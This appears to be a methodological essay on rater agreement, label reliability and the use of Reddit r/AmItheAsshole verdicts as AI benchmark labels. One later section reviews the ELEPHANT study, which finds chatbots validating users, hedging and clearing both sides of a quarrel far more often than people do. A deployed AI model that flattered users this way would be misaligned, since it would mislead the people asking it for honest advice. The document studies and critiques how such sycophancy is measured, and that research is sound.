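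Their example is WordSim-353, a benchmark in which 13 people rated the similarity of 353 word pairs on a scale from 1 to 10. Researchers compare models with the mean of the 13 ratings for each pair. Wong and Paritosh measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items. Reliability was 0.590 for one rating and 0.950 for the mean of 13. They also collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair, and the means from the two sets had a reliability of 0.940.

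The *Spearman–Brown formula* predicts this increase. If $R_1$ is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of the mean of $k$ ratings is

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

For WordSim-353, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the mean of 13 ratings a reliability of 13 × 0.59/(1 + 12 × 0.59), or 0.95. With enough raters, the mean rating can be reliable for almost any question. If one rating has a reliability of 0.2, the mean of 36 ratings has a reliability of 0.9.

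Wong and Paritosh hope that reporting the higher figure will make it easier to publish reliable data on subjective topics such as toxicity. That seems reasonable for a benchmark meant to measure average opinion. But the formula treats disagreement the same way whether the raters were careless or had different definitions, and averaging makes the result more repeatable in both cases. Wong and Paritosh recommend publishing both figures, since the lower one describes the labelling process and the higher one describes the data that people use.

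The Spearman–Brown formula applies to averages, and Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent coefficient for majority votes. The effect of a majority vote can still be calculated for a single item. Suppose 60% of a population reads "toxic" as "insulting" and would apply the label to a comment, while 40% reads it as "likely to incite violence" and would not. The arithmetic is the same as in Condorcet's theorem, except that neither reading has to be correct. The last column gives the probability that two separate panels would return the same label.

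| Raters per panel | Majority returns the 60% reading | Two panels agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 5 | 68% | 57% |
| 25 | 85% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 96% |

If each panel had 101 raters, a second panel would almost always reproduce the first panel's label, even though 40% of the population means something else by it. Two individuals would still agree only 52% of the time. A panel from another forum, where that other meaning is more common, might reliably give the opposite label.

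### Asking the same rater twice

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, tested how often raters repeat their own answers in four language tasks. They also counted how few papers report this check, and Harvey and colleagues cite that count. More than half of the 56 papers that reported it were about machine translation. Fifteen did not make clear how long raters waited before answering again, and most of the rest repeated the items in the same session, when raters might still have remembered their answers.

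In the experiment, 16 crowd workers labelled 50 items for each of four tasks and did so again two weeks later. The tasks were to recognise offensive language, classify sentiment, decide whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), and decide whether an expression refers to something (anaphora).

| Task | Two raters agree | A rater agrees with himself or herself | Gap in percentage points |
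|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 7.5 |

On average, the workers changed about a quarter of their answers, and even the most consistent worker changed 18.5%. Abercrombie and colleagues had chosen items on which earlier raters disagreed, so people are probably more consistent on ordinary items. Some of the inconsistency may also come from inattention, a known problem with crowd workers.

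The gap between the two kinds of agreement is more informative than either number alone because it gives a rough idea of how much disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. If all the workers had used the same criteria and made random slips at similar rates, two workers would have agreed about as often as one worker gave the same label to the same item twice. The gap was by far the largest for entailment, which fits the suggestion that people use different standards for whether one sentence "follows" from another. This evidence is weak because the samples were small and a worker who consistently misread the instructions would also widen the gap.

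Abercrombie and colleagues proposed diagnosing individual items by looking at whether raters agree with each other and whether each rater gives the same answer when asked again. If raters disagree with each other but are each consistent, the item is probably subjective. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling was poor. To test this, they asked two researchers to label the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Neither kind of agreement differed significantly between the three groups. However, the two researchers' own agreement on the groups was low, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

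Abercrombie and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which raters became less consistent as the delay between ratings grew, from minutes to days in one study and from a week to a month in the other. After a short delay, raters may repeat answers they remember, while a long delay gives them time to change their minds. In either case, researchers cannot tell from a changed answer whether the rater slipped, hesitated between two defensible readings, or had adopted a new criterion.

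### Separating items, raters and lapses

The statistical framework of Chew and colleagues combines these comparisons in one model. The simpler version assumes that each item has a single true label and that errors depend on the item, the rater and a residual that covers momentary lapses. The fuller version adds each rater's consistent difference from the shared interpretation, so each rater has a personal truth for each item. Because labels are categories, the model uses these quantities to predict a label's probability rather than the label itself.

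Chew and colleagues estimated how much errors vary by item, rater and round in VariErr, whose four raters reviewed all the labels and explanations two months later. When they defined an error as a departure from the consensus, errors varied more by item (a standard deviation of 0.74) than by rater (0.30) or round (0.22). When they defined an error as a label that its own rater later rejected, errors varied far more by rater (1.19) than by item (0.05). Some raters rejected their own labels much more often than others, but the rate of rejection hardly differed between items.

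They also developed a test of whether a task has one shared truth, based on which labels the raters accepted in the second round. If $V_{kij}$ is 1 when judge $k$ accepts the label that rater $i$ gave to item $j$, the model is

$$\operatorname{logit} P(V_{kij} = 1) = \alpha + u_i + v_k + w_j + x_{ik}$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and the terms after α stand for the rater who gave the label, the judge, the item and the rater-judge pair. If people share one truth and only item difficulty matters, the item term should vary much more than the others. If people have their own truths, the rater and pair terms should vary most, because some people would regularly accept each other's labels while others would not.

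| Source of variation | Estimated variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Pair of rater and judge | 0.23 |
| Rater who gave the label | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe VariErr better than a single shared truth. These estimates look more mixed to me than that.

The item term varied far more than the rater and pair terms, as we would expect if there were a shared truth. The largest source of variation was how strict each judge was. The 16 pairs include each person judging their own labels, so the pair term may partly reflect people accepting their own earlier decisions. The estimates for people are also rough because there were only four raters. Chew and colleagues caution that two people may accept each other's labels because they share a shortcut or had the same training, rather than because they share a legitimate perspective.

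How much of this researchers can separate depends on the judgements they collect.

| Judgements | What they can help separate |
|---|---|
| Several people label each item once, and each person labels only one item | Divisive items from easy ones |
| The same people each label many of the same items once | Also, strict raters from lenient ones |
| The same people label the same items again later | Also, lapses from stable departures |
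| They also explain their labels or answer a question about each criterion | Also, different criteria from other stable departures |

Most published agreement coefficients need only data of the first or second kind. Forum verdicts often provide only the first kind, since many commenters may appear only once in the data. Chew and colleagues recommend collecting repeated judgements from raters who label the same items and recording who the raters are. They expect the extra cost to be modest.

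### How many items and how many raters

A benchmark can have reliable labels and still be too small to show which of two models is better. With a fixed budget for judgements, its makers have to choose between more items and more raters per item.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice by simulation. They fitted distributions to datasets with several human ratings per item and drew three sets of answers from them: one for the human raters, one for a model A that answers exactly as people do, and one for a model B with added noise. Model A is better by design, so a good benchmark should detect the difference. They counted the difference as detected if the p-value was at most 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large between two equally good models.

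The best choice depended mostly on the metric. Accuracy compares majority answers, while total variation measures the distance between the full distributions of answers. The table shows the smallest successful budget for each metric at one level of noise.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 judgements, 1 per item | 1,000 judgements, 120 per item |
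| DICES (safety of chatbot conversations) | 1,000 judgements, 1 per item | 500 judgements, 80 per item |
| D3code (offensive language across cultures) | 2,500 judgements, 2 per item | 1,000 judgements, 140 per item |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the work as showing that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few, and that about 1,000 judgements can be enough if researchers divide them well. They add that a benchmark based on majority votes generally gains more from extra items. The budgets in the right-hand column are small because they cover only about six to eight items each. That may be enough in a simulation, but a real model may fail on only one kind of comment, and eight items could easily miss that kind. Pandita and colleagues did not try other patterns of noise or test their recommendations on newly collected data.

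Extra raters can make accuracy a worse guide. In one simulation based on the toxicity data, with 2,500 judgements in total, model A had the higher accuracy in 86% of runs with one rater per item, 70% with five and 41% with 100. Using more raters per item leaves fewer items, which makes the result more variable. The simulation also takes as many answers from each model as from the raters and pools them, which tends to cancel out model B's noise. Extra raters may do less harm in benchmarks that take only one answer from each model, since there are no model answers to pool.

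Other studies support the view that the metric matters, but they do not support one fixed number of judgements. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of translation systems were more stable when one person rated each document than when two people rated each of half as many documents. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), another simulation study, detecting a difference in mean absolute error took at least 25 raters per item even with 1,000 items, or at least 25,000 judgements in total. The number needed rises as the two models being compared become more similar.

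These calculations can be too optimistic if they treat every judgement as independent. When a strict rater labels 20 comments, all 20 labels reflect that strictness, so they provide less evidence than labels from 20 different people. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulations with real ratings and tracked who gave each one.

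In the toxicity dataset, the same raters labelled all the comments in each batch of 20. Accounting for these batches raised the smallest number of judgements needed from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy and from 500 to 1,000 for mean absolute error. For mean absolute error, the best number of raters per item also rose from 9 to 20. In DICES, every rater labelled every conversation. When 20% of model B's answers were noisy, 25,000 judgements were enough to detect the difference in accuracy if the simulation did not account for which rater gave each label, but 50,000 were not enough if it did.

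Most public datasets omit the identifiers that link a rater's labels across items. Without these identifiers, nobody can check whether a reported difference between two models depends on a few unusually strict raters.

### Different causes, same agreement

Suppose a comment can be "toxic" because it is insulting or because it could incite violence, and the two criteria give the same answer for 64% of the comments in a dataset. In the first of three imaginary groups of raters, everyone uses the same criterion but mislabels 10% of comments at random. In the second, half the raters always use one criterion and half always use the other, without mistakes. In the third, every rater picks one of the two criteria at random for each judgement.

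| | Same criterion, with slips | Two fixed camps | Switching criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| A rater agrees with himself or herself later | 82% | 100% | 82% |
| Two raters agree where the criteria match | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Two raters agree where the criteria conflict | 82% | 50% | 50% |

Percentage agreement between raters is the same in all three groups. If half the labels are "toxic", kappa is 0.64 in each group and alpha is practically the same, so none of these statistics can show that the label is unstable in the second and third groups. Repeating the judgements identifies the two camps, but it cannot distinguish raters who switch criteria from raters who make mistakes.

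Researchers can make that distinction by measuring agreement on particular kinds of items. Artstein, in a chapter on agreement between annotators, warns that overall coefficients can hide variation between kinds of items and recommends using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data. To calculate the last two rows, though, researchers have to know which comments meet which criterion, so they need votes on each criterion, like those Rair and colleagues collected. They also need to rule out that the comments in the last row are just harder to understand.

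If the two criteria happened to match on every comment in the dataset, the two camps would give identical labels. They would disagree only when someone added a comment that was insulting but harmless, or polite but dangerous.

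## Reddit moral verdicts as benchmark labels

People who post on r/AmItheAsshole ask only whether they behaved badly, but some of the five answers commenters can give also judge the other people in the story.

| Tag | Wording | The poster is | The other party is |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the asshole | at fault | not at fault, or not judged |
| NTA | Not the asshole | not at fault | at fault, or not judged |
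| ESH | Everyone sucks here | at fault | at fault |
| NAH | No assholes here | not at fault | not at fault |
| INFO | More information needed | undecided | undecided |

The two most common verdicts, YTA and NTA, are also the two with unclear meanings. In *Scruples*, Lourie and colleagues translate NTA as "other is wrong". In *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, however, Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025) treat NTA as a verdict on the poster alone.

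In *Scruples*, a man's post about shutting his door on an insurance salesperson received seven votes, all of them NTA, so the dataset records that the salesperson was in the wrong. The seven commenters may have meant that, since they could have written NAH if they thought nobody had done wrong. But "not the asshole" is also the natural reply to "am I the asshole?", so they may all have given it without blaming the salesperson.

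### How a post gets its official verdict

Eighteen hours after a post goes up, a bot gives it an official verdict, which appears next to the title. There are conflicting published descriptions of how the bot chooses the verdict. According to *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022), it takes the tag from the highest-scoring comment, where the score is upvotes minus downvotes. According to Goglia and colleagues, it adds up the upvotes of all comments with the same tag. In a third description, the bot tallies the comments.

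These rules can give one post three different labels. Suppose one ESH comment has 900 points, three YTA comments have 400 each, and ten NTA comments have 20 each. The verdict is ESH by the top comment, YTA by summed upvotes, and NTA by the number of comments.

The top-voted comment seems most likely to have determined the official verdict during the period that Nguyen and colleagues studied, which ends in April 2020. They cite the forum's own FAQ, and the forum gives a point to the user who wrote the top-voted verdict. However, Goglia and colleagues also drew on the forum's rules, and the procedure may have changed between the two studies. A simple tally of comments is harder to reconcile with their data, because in threads whose official verdict was ESH or NAH, that verdict had apparently not been the most common one among the comments.

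A dataset that counts comments will sometimes disagree with the forum, probably most often on posts where the official verdict blames everyone or no one. It may also count comments that the forum ignores, such as those with a misspelled tag or several tags. Goglia and colleagues found that only a few comments have these problems, while about half contain no verdict at all, and the forum ignores those too. They corrected the misspelled tags, and Lourie and colleagues used rules to choose one verdict when a comment contained several.

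Some verdicts are much more common than others, whether one counts comments or official verdicts. The first column of figures below shows individual votes in part of *Scruples*, and the second shows official verdicts on about 42,000 later posts.

| Verdict | Votes, November 2018 to April 2019 | Official verdicts, November 2022 to April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| NTA | 54.4% | 72% |
| YTA | 29.8% | 16% |
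| NAH | 8.9% | 5% |
| ESH | 4.8% | 4% |
| INFO | 2.1% | 2% |

The two columns measure different things, so the difference between them does not show a trend. But Nguyen and colleagues report that NTA was the official verdict on 55% of posts in 2019, which suggests that the forum later cleared posters more often. The posts may have changed, or the voters may have become more lenient. Either way, a model that always answered NTA would have matched 55% of the official verdicts in 2019 and 72% in the later period.

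### One comment, one vote

*Scruples* counts each top-level comment (a direct reply to the post) as one vote. The average post has 19 votes, but the median has only eight, because a small number of posts attract thousands. Eight votes are a small sample of a forum with millions of members. If 60% of its users would clear a poster and 40% would blame them, a majority of eight randomly chosen users would blame the poster 17% of the time, and the eight would split evenly 23% of the time.

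Requiring more votes makes the labels more reliable but removes most of the posts. Chen and colleagues began with 102,998 posts from Nguyen and colleagues' collection, but only 9,998 had at least 50 top-level comments with a usable verdict. The requirement probably also favours posts whose authors the forum blamed, because posts with a YTA verdict in the full collection drew 108 comments on average and those with an NTA verdict drew 79.

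Posters can edit their stories in response to comments, for example to add a fact that someone asked about, so voters may not all have judged the same text. Lourie and colleagues therefore recovered each original text from a copy that a bot had saved in the comments, and dropped the post if they could not find one. This keeps edits that give away the verdict out of the model's input. But people who voted after an edit may have relied on information missing from the original text, so the label may not match it.

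Chen and colleagues also counted comments rather than upvotes, for two reasons. Reddit shows only the current upvote total, so another team could not reproduce the count later. Chen and colleagues write that upvotes also tend to be heavily skewed towards the majority or official verdict, because people follow earlier voters.

### From five verdicts to two

Many studies only need to know whether the poster was at fault. When Nguyen and colleagues compare two classes, they group ESH with YTA and NAH with NTA. Chen and colleagues do the same and drop INFO, which produces the figure of 54% against the author of the "twig" post.

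A stricter approach is to keep only posts with a clear verdict about one person. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, used 11,270 posts on which at least 70% of judgements agreed on either YTA or NTA. They rewrote each post with every combination of genders for the poster and the other party, and asked four models for a verdict on each version. Changing a gender changed 5% to 19% of verdicts, depending on the model. When the other party was a woman rather than a man, the odds that a model would blame the poster were 2.7 to 9.2 times as high.

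The forum's verdicts matter less to this result than they would to an accuracy score. Sharma and colleagues used the verdicts to select unambiguous posts, but compared each model's answers with its own answers to other versions of the same post, so a wrong community label would not create a gender difference. This selection limits the result to clear cases. The effect may be larger on contested posts, since human agreement was slightly lower on posts where a model's verdict changed than on the others.

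Models that must choose between two verdicts also merge categories themselves. In one post, the poster refused to move near a partner's university because the degree seemed unlikely to justify the rent and debt. GPT-5 mini answered NTA when the partner was a man. When the partner was a woman, it answered YTA and explained, "You're both at fault". On the forum, that explanation fits ESH. The two-way label correctly records that the model blamed the poster but omits that it also blamed the partner.

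### Where the boundaries between verdicts blur

Two people can disagree about a verdict even when neither has to make a moral judgement. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, includes a test of this. They collected 2,939 forum posts from early 2025 and tested how four models' verdicts changed with the wording of the post and the instructions. In one condition, the models received only the post, with no request for a verdict, and replied in their own words. GPT-4.1-mini then sorted the replies into the five verdicts.

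To check the sorting, two people independently sorted 100 replies, chosen to include many ambiguous ones. They only had to decide which verdict each reply expressed.

| | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Five verdicts | 66.1% | 0.57 |
| Two verdicts (narrator at fault or not) | 88.7% | 0.76 |

These figures are less precise than they look. According to the paper's appendix, only 59 replies remained after duplicates were removed, and 39 of 59 is 66.1%. The appendix gives a slightly different kappa, 0.588, for those 59 replies.

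The disagreements were mostly about whether a reply blamed the narrator alone (YTA) or everyone (ESH), and whether it cleared everyone (NAH) or gave no verdict (INFO). Merging the verdicts removes these distinctions, because YTA and ESH both put the narrator at fault, while NAH and INFO do not. The higher kappa supports using the merged labels to test whether a model blames the narrator, but the finer labels are no more reliable than before.

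The meaning of INFO also changed in this study. On the forum, it means that the poster left out something needed for a verdict. The instructions to GPT-4.1-mini used it for replies that gave advice or a summary without moral judgement. A reply that showed a full understanding of the story and suggested an apology without blaming anyone would therefore get the same label as a request for a missing fact.

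GPT-4.1-mini used this category too often. It put 40% of the checked replies there, while the two people put 15% to 19% there. Across the five verdicts, it agreed with one person 47.5% of the time and with the other 55.9%. One of the study's most striking results is therefore uncertain. The free-form replies differed from the same model's verdict under the ordinary instructions in 55% of cases, but some of these differences may be sorting errors. The evidence is better that models blame the narrator less when nobody asks them for a verdict, because GPT-4.1-mini agreed well with people on that question (kappa between 0.79 and 0.90).

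Small changes to the instructions also affected models' verdicts when they had to choose from a list. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task, changed 22.5%. Repeating the same request changed about 8%. A model's score against forum labels can therefore depend on prompt choices unrelated to the quarrel. The models tested (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

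Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that retelling a story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, which they attribute to the models' sensitivity to narrative perspective. The wording of the answer options may explain some of these changes. The prompts that asked for an explanation before the verdict defined NTA on forum posts as meaning that the other party was to blame. For first-person retellings, the matching option meant only that the main poster was not in the wrong. If a model judged that nobody was at fault, only one option (NAH) was correct for the original post, but two were correct for the retelling. If the prompts in the main experiment had the same wording, some verdicts may have changed because the label's meaning changed.

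### Do commenters vote independently?

Lourie and colleagues counted only top-level comments partly to make the votes more independent, but commenters can still read the thread before they reply.

In the data from November 2022 to April 2023, the top comment appeared on average 14.5 minutes after the post, although voting stayed open for 18 hours and posts drew an average of 140 comments. This is a reason to suspect that early votes have an outsized effect, since an early comment has more time to collect upvotes and every upvote makes it more visible. But people who reply quickly may simply express what most readers would have thought anyway. The average time is consistent with both explanations.

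Chen and colleagues tested social influence directly in an experiment with 2,159 people recruited online. Each participant read two of the 135 dilemmas and gave a verdict and a confidence rating. Some then saw how the forum had split, how certain each side had sounded, or both, while a control group did an unrelated task about the topic of the post. Everyone then answered again. A judgement counted as weakened if the participant changed the verdict or became less confident, and as strengthened if the verdict stayed the same and confidence rose.

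| What participants saw | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| The split | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Each side's certainty | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The percentages for strengthening exclude judgements that already had the highest confidence rating. Because what each participant saw was chosen at random, the differences from the control group are good evidence that the information caused the changes.

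The direction of the changes matters more for a benchmark than their total. Among participants who saw only the split, 27.3% of minority judgements weakened, compared with 7.9% of majority judgements. If commenters react the same way, a small early lead could grow because people on the losing side change their vote or decide not to post. The experiment does not show how often this happens. A weakened judgement may be only a drop in confidence, which would not change a tag on the forum. The participants also saw percentages without any arguments, while forum users see a ranked list of comments, some of them persuasive or funny.

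Goglia and colleagues compared comments written before and after the official verdict in 4,695 of the forum's threads, which contained about four million comments. Only 1% of users came back to post a new verdict afterwards, so the comparison is mostly between different people. In a sample of 800 threads, the mix of verdicts in the last 50 comments before the announcement differed significantly from the mix in the 50 after it. The two preceding blocks of 50 did not differ.

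Goglia and colleagues describe the overall result as "anti-conformity", but their detailed results are mixed. In the 12 hours after a YTA or NTA verdict, new commenters gave the official verdict slightly more often than commenters had just before it. After an ESH or NAH verdict, they gave it less often. The overall level of disagreement stayed about the same, and many more comments contained no verdict. The researchers conclude that there was no collective movement towards the majority or away from it.

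Goglia and colleagues also warn against attributing the changes to the verdict. People who open a thread after 18 hours may differ from those who saw it earlier, and Reddit may show them the comments in a different order. When the researchers repeated part of the analysis as if the verdict had been announced at six and 12 hours, they found much smaller shifts. A steady drift over time is therefore a less likely explanation, but the thread's readership could still change around the time of the real announcement.

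The two studies measured different things, so their findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues tested whether people reconsider after seeing a split, by comparing each person's two answers. Goglia and colleagues asked whether newcomers vote differently once a thread has an official verdict. The bot calculates that verdict only once, so the newcomers' votes can't change it. Those votes affect only datasets that count comments regardless of when they were posted.

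Neither study measured influence among the commenters who produce the official label. Measuring it would take an experiment on the forum that hid earlier comments and scores from randomly chosen users until they had voted. Without one, the experiment by Chen and colleagues is the better evidence that the votes are not independent, though it gives little indication of how many labels would change if the votes were independent.

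### From verdicts to a sycophancy score

The best-known use of these verdicts in AI safety is to test whether chatbots flatter people who ask for advice. In the 2025 version of this test, Cheng and colleagues treated the top comment's verdict as correct and counted a model as wrong when it cleared a poster whom the forum had blamed. The error rate averaged 42% across models and ranged from 18% to 65%.

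This kind of error rate does not distinguish between a model that clears the poster to please them and one that does so because its moral standards differ from the forum's. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in *ELEPHANT*, a later version of the same work, and redesign the test. They call the crowd's judgement a "pragmatic baseline" and leave open how a model should ideally behave.

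ELEPHANT measures what its developers call *social sycophancy*, the excessive protection of the user's desired self-image. GPT-4o checks each reply for three habits: *validation* (reassuring users about their feelings or views), *indirectness* (hedging instead of giving clear guidance) and *framing* (accepting the assumptions in the question). For each habit *d*, the score of model *m* on a set of prompts *P* is

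$$S^{d}_{m,P} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left(s^{d}_{m}(p) - s^{d}_{\text{human}}(p)\right)$$

Here $s^{d}_{m}(p)$ is 1 if the model's reply to prompt *p* shows the habit and 0 if it does not, and $s^{d}_{\text{human}}(p)$ is defined the same way for a human reply. A score of 0.50 means the model showed the habit 50 percentage points more often than people did.

A fourth measure, *moral sycophancy*, works differently. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose authors the forum had cleared and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other party's side. They then asked models to answer only YTA or NTA to both versions. With $p_i$ as the original and $p'_i$ as the rewritten post, the score is the share of pairs in which the model clears both narrators:

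$$S^{\text{moral}}_{m} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i} s^{\text{NTA}}_{m}(p_i)\, s^{\text{NTA}}_{m}(p'_i)$$

The four sets of prompts depend on the forum's verdicts to very different degrees. The results are averages for 11 models.

| Prompts | Role of the forum's verdict | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,027 open-ended requests for advice | None | Human replies | Validation +50 points, indirectness +63, framing +28 |
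| 2,000 posts with the verdict YTA | Selects the posts | Top-voted comments | Validation +50 points, indirectness +57, framing +34 |
| 3,777 statements containing doubtful assumptions | None | A fixed rate of 50% | Framing +36 points |
| 1,591 posts with the verdict NTA, and their rewritten versions | Selects the posts and implies that the other party was wrong | The model's two answers | Both sides cleared in 48% of pairs |

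These models also reassured and hedged more than people did in the open-ended requests, so that broad finding does not depend on Reddit's moral judgement. The scores on those requests do depend on what the human advisers happened to write and on how well GPT-4o recognises the habits. On a sample of 450 replies, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human experts at least 83% of the time on each habit.

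The forum affects the scores on the YTA posts in two ways. A post enters the set because the forum blamed its author, and the human reply used for comparison is a top-voted comment, which usually blames the author too and is unlikely to reassure the poster or hedge. The score therefore measures how much a chatbot's replies differ from the kind of comment that gets the most votes on r/AmItheAsshole, where bluntness is part of the format. A reply from a sympathetic but honest friend might also score as sycophantic.

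### Clearing both sides

The moral measure is meant to avoid the problem of different standards. Cheng and colleagues argue that a model should not side with both people in the same conflict, whatever its values are. In one of their examples, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother after the mother said "you know nothing". In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to call her daughter young and stupid. GPT-4o cleared both, while Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the mother.

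The score does not depend on which side a model favours, so a model that disagreed with the forum on every post could still get a perfect 0. But the score is evidence of sycophancy only if at least one of the two people was at fault. Clearing both sides is inconsistent if commenters use NTA to say that the other party was wrong. But if some of them use it to say only that the poster was not wrong, the set may include conflicts in which nobody did wrong. On one reading, the salesperson post is such a case, and a fair judge might well clear both the man who shut the door and the person who had knocked on it. With only YTA and NTA to choose from, a model that would otherwise answer NAH would have to answer NTA twice, and ELEPHANT would score it as sycophantic.

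Conflicts in which neither side was at fault probably do not explain most of the result. They would raise the score of any model that judged them correctly, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared both sides in only 15% of pairs, GPT-5 in 22% and Llama-3-8B in 68%. Unless Claude and Gemini wrongly blamed someone in a large share of these conflicts, most of Llama's score must come from something else. The results come from 2025 tests, so they are weak evidence about the models people use in late 2026.

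The rewriting is another possible source of error. No forum user voted on the rewritten posts, so Cheng and colleagues infer that the narrators deserve blame because the forum had cleared the other side. If GPT-4o left out the detail that made someone's behaviour wrong, or added an excuse, NTA could be the right answer to the text the model read. Human votes on a sample of the rewritten posts would show how often this happens.

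Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling posts in the first person, without references to Reddit but still from the narrator's side, changed 21.3% of the models' verdicts. In every group of rewrites for which they report a direction, more verdicts moved towards blaming the narrator than away from it. Rewriting alone therefore does not seem to make models more lenient, and it is unlikely to explain verdicts that clear both sides. Particular posts could still have lost a decisive detail when they were rewritten.

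A low moral score can be misleading too. The formula counts only pairs with two NTA answers, so a model that blamed everyone or never gave a verdict would score 0. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama-3-8B to reduce all three habits at once. It scored 0.00 on the moral measure, but it gave neither verdict on most prompts.

They also compared a model's replies to the two sides using the three habits instead of the verdicts. On average, models validated both narrators in 60% of pairs, were indirect with both in 41%, and accepted both accounts of the situation in 76%. These percentages should be read more cautiously than the 48%, because a counsellor can acknowledge the feelings of both people in a quarrel without contradicting herself, even if one of them is clearly at fault.

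The fine-tuning experiment also used forum comments as a training target. Cheng and colleagues built pairs of model replies to posts from the YTA set and to prompts from two of the other sets. They trained the model to prefer the reply that matched the human one in whether it showed a given habit, such as validation or indirectness. For YTA posts, this made the tone of a top-voted comment the target. On YTA posts held back from training, Llama-3-8B's excess validation fell from 58 to 21 percentage points and its excess indirectness from 75 to 11. Cheng and colleagues note that Reddit's judgements reflect the views of its users and, more broadly, Western and American norms, so a model trained this way may learn those norms as well as learning to flatter less.

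## How the choice of label changes scores and rankings

Five raters judge each of the ten yes/no items in an invented benchmark. They are unanimous on five items and split three to two on the other five. Model A matches the majority on four of the unanimous items and all five split items. Model B matches it on all five unanimous items but only three split items.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
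| Accuracy against the majority label | 90% | 80% |
| Expected agreement with a randomly chosen rater | 70% | 76% |
| Accuracy after dropping the contested items | 80% | 100% |

Model A is ahead on the first score and Model B on the other two, although all three scores are based on the same answers and votes.

*Expected agreement* is the chance that a model's answer matches that of a rater picked at random. On a unanimous item, it is 1 if the model gives the raters' answer and 0 if it doesn't. On an item where raters split three to two, it is 0.6 if the model gives the majority answer and 0.4 if it gives the minority answer. Averaged over the ten items, Model A's expected agreement is (4 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 5 × 0.6)/10 = 0.70, and Model B's is (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4)/10 = 0.76.

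No model could reach 100% on this score, because no single answer can match raters who disagree. If $p_i(k)$ is the share of raters who gave answer $k$ to item $i$, and $a_i$ is the model's answer, then for $n$ items

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(a_i) \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_k p_i(k)$$

The right-hand side is the score of a model that always gives the most common answer, which is the highest possible score. Here it is (5 × 1 + 5 × 0.6)/10, or 80%, so Model B is only four points below the maximum. Two people drawn at random from a large population that split this way would always agree on the unanimous items and would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) on the contested ones, which is 76% overall. Model B therefore agrees with people as often as they agree with one another.

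The two scores rank the models differently because they deduct different amounts for mistakes. Majority accuracy deducts 1 for every mistake. Expected agreement deducts $2m - 1$ for a mistake on a two-answer item, where $m$ is the majority's share. This is 1 for a unanimous item and 0.2 for a three-to-two item. Under expected agreement, Model A therefore loses 1 for its single mistake, while Model B loses a total of 0.4 for its two.

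Which model is better depends on why the raters disagreed. If the contested items are hard factual questions that some raters got wrong, the majority is probably right on most of them, and Model A deserves credit for all five. If the raters used different criteria, giving the answer chosen by two raters instead of three is hardly a mistake, while Model A's answer to the unanimous item contradicts every rater.

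The ceiling could also come from raters using different criteria, even if they make no mistakes. Suppose three of the raters always correctly judge whether an item is insulting, the other two always correctly judge whether it incites harm, and all five record their answer as "toxic" or "not toxic". A model that has to answer "Is it toxic?" can't score above 80%. If the benchmark had separate questions about insult and incitement, a model could match every rater on every item.

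Concern that majority labels overstate a model's performance dates back to at least 2021, when Gordon and colleagues proposed *disagreement deconvolution*. This method estimates the label each rater would give consistently, without momentary lapses, and compares the model's answers with those individual labels instead of the majority's.

### The highest possible score on *Scruples*

The ceiling is easy to calculate in the invented benchmark because the votes are the whole population. The votes on a forum post are only a sample of what its users think, so even a predictor that knew exactly how opinion was divided would sometimes get the winning label wrong. Lourie and colleagues developed BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus) to estimate how well such a predictor, or *oracle*, would do on *Scruples*.

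1. BEST treats the votes on each post as random draws from the unknown shares of users who would give each of the five verdicts.
2. It estimates how those shares usually vary from post to post. For this it uses a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of shares that add up to one, and chooses the parameters $\hat{\alpha}$ that best fit the votes on all posts.
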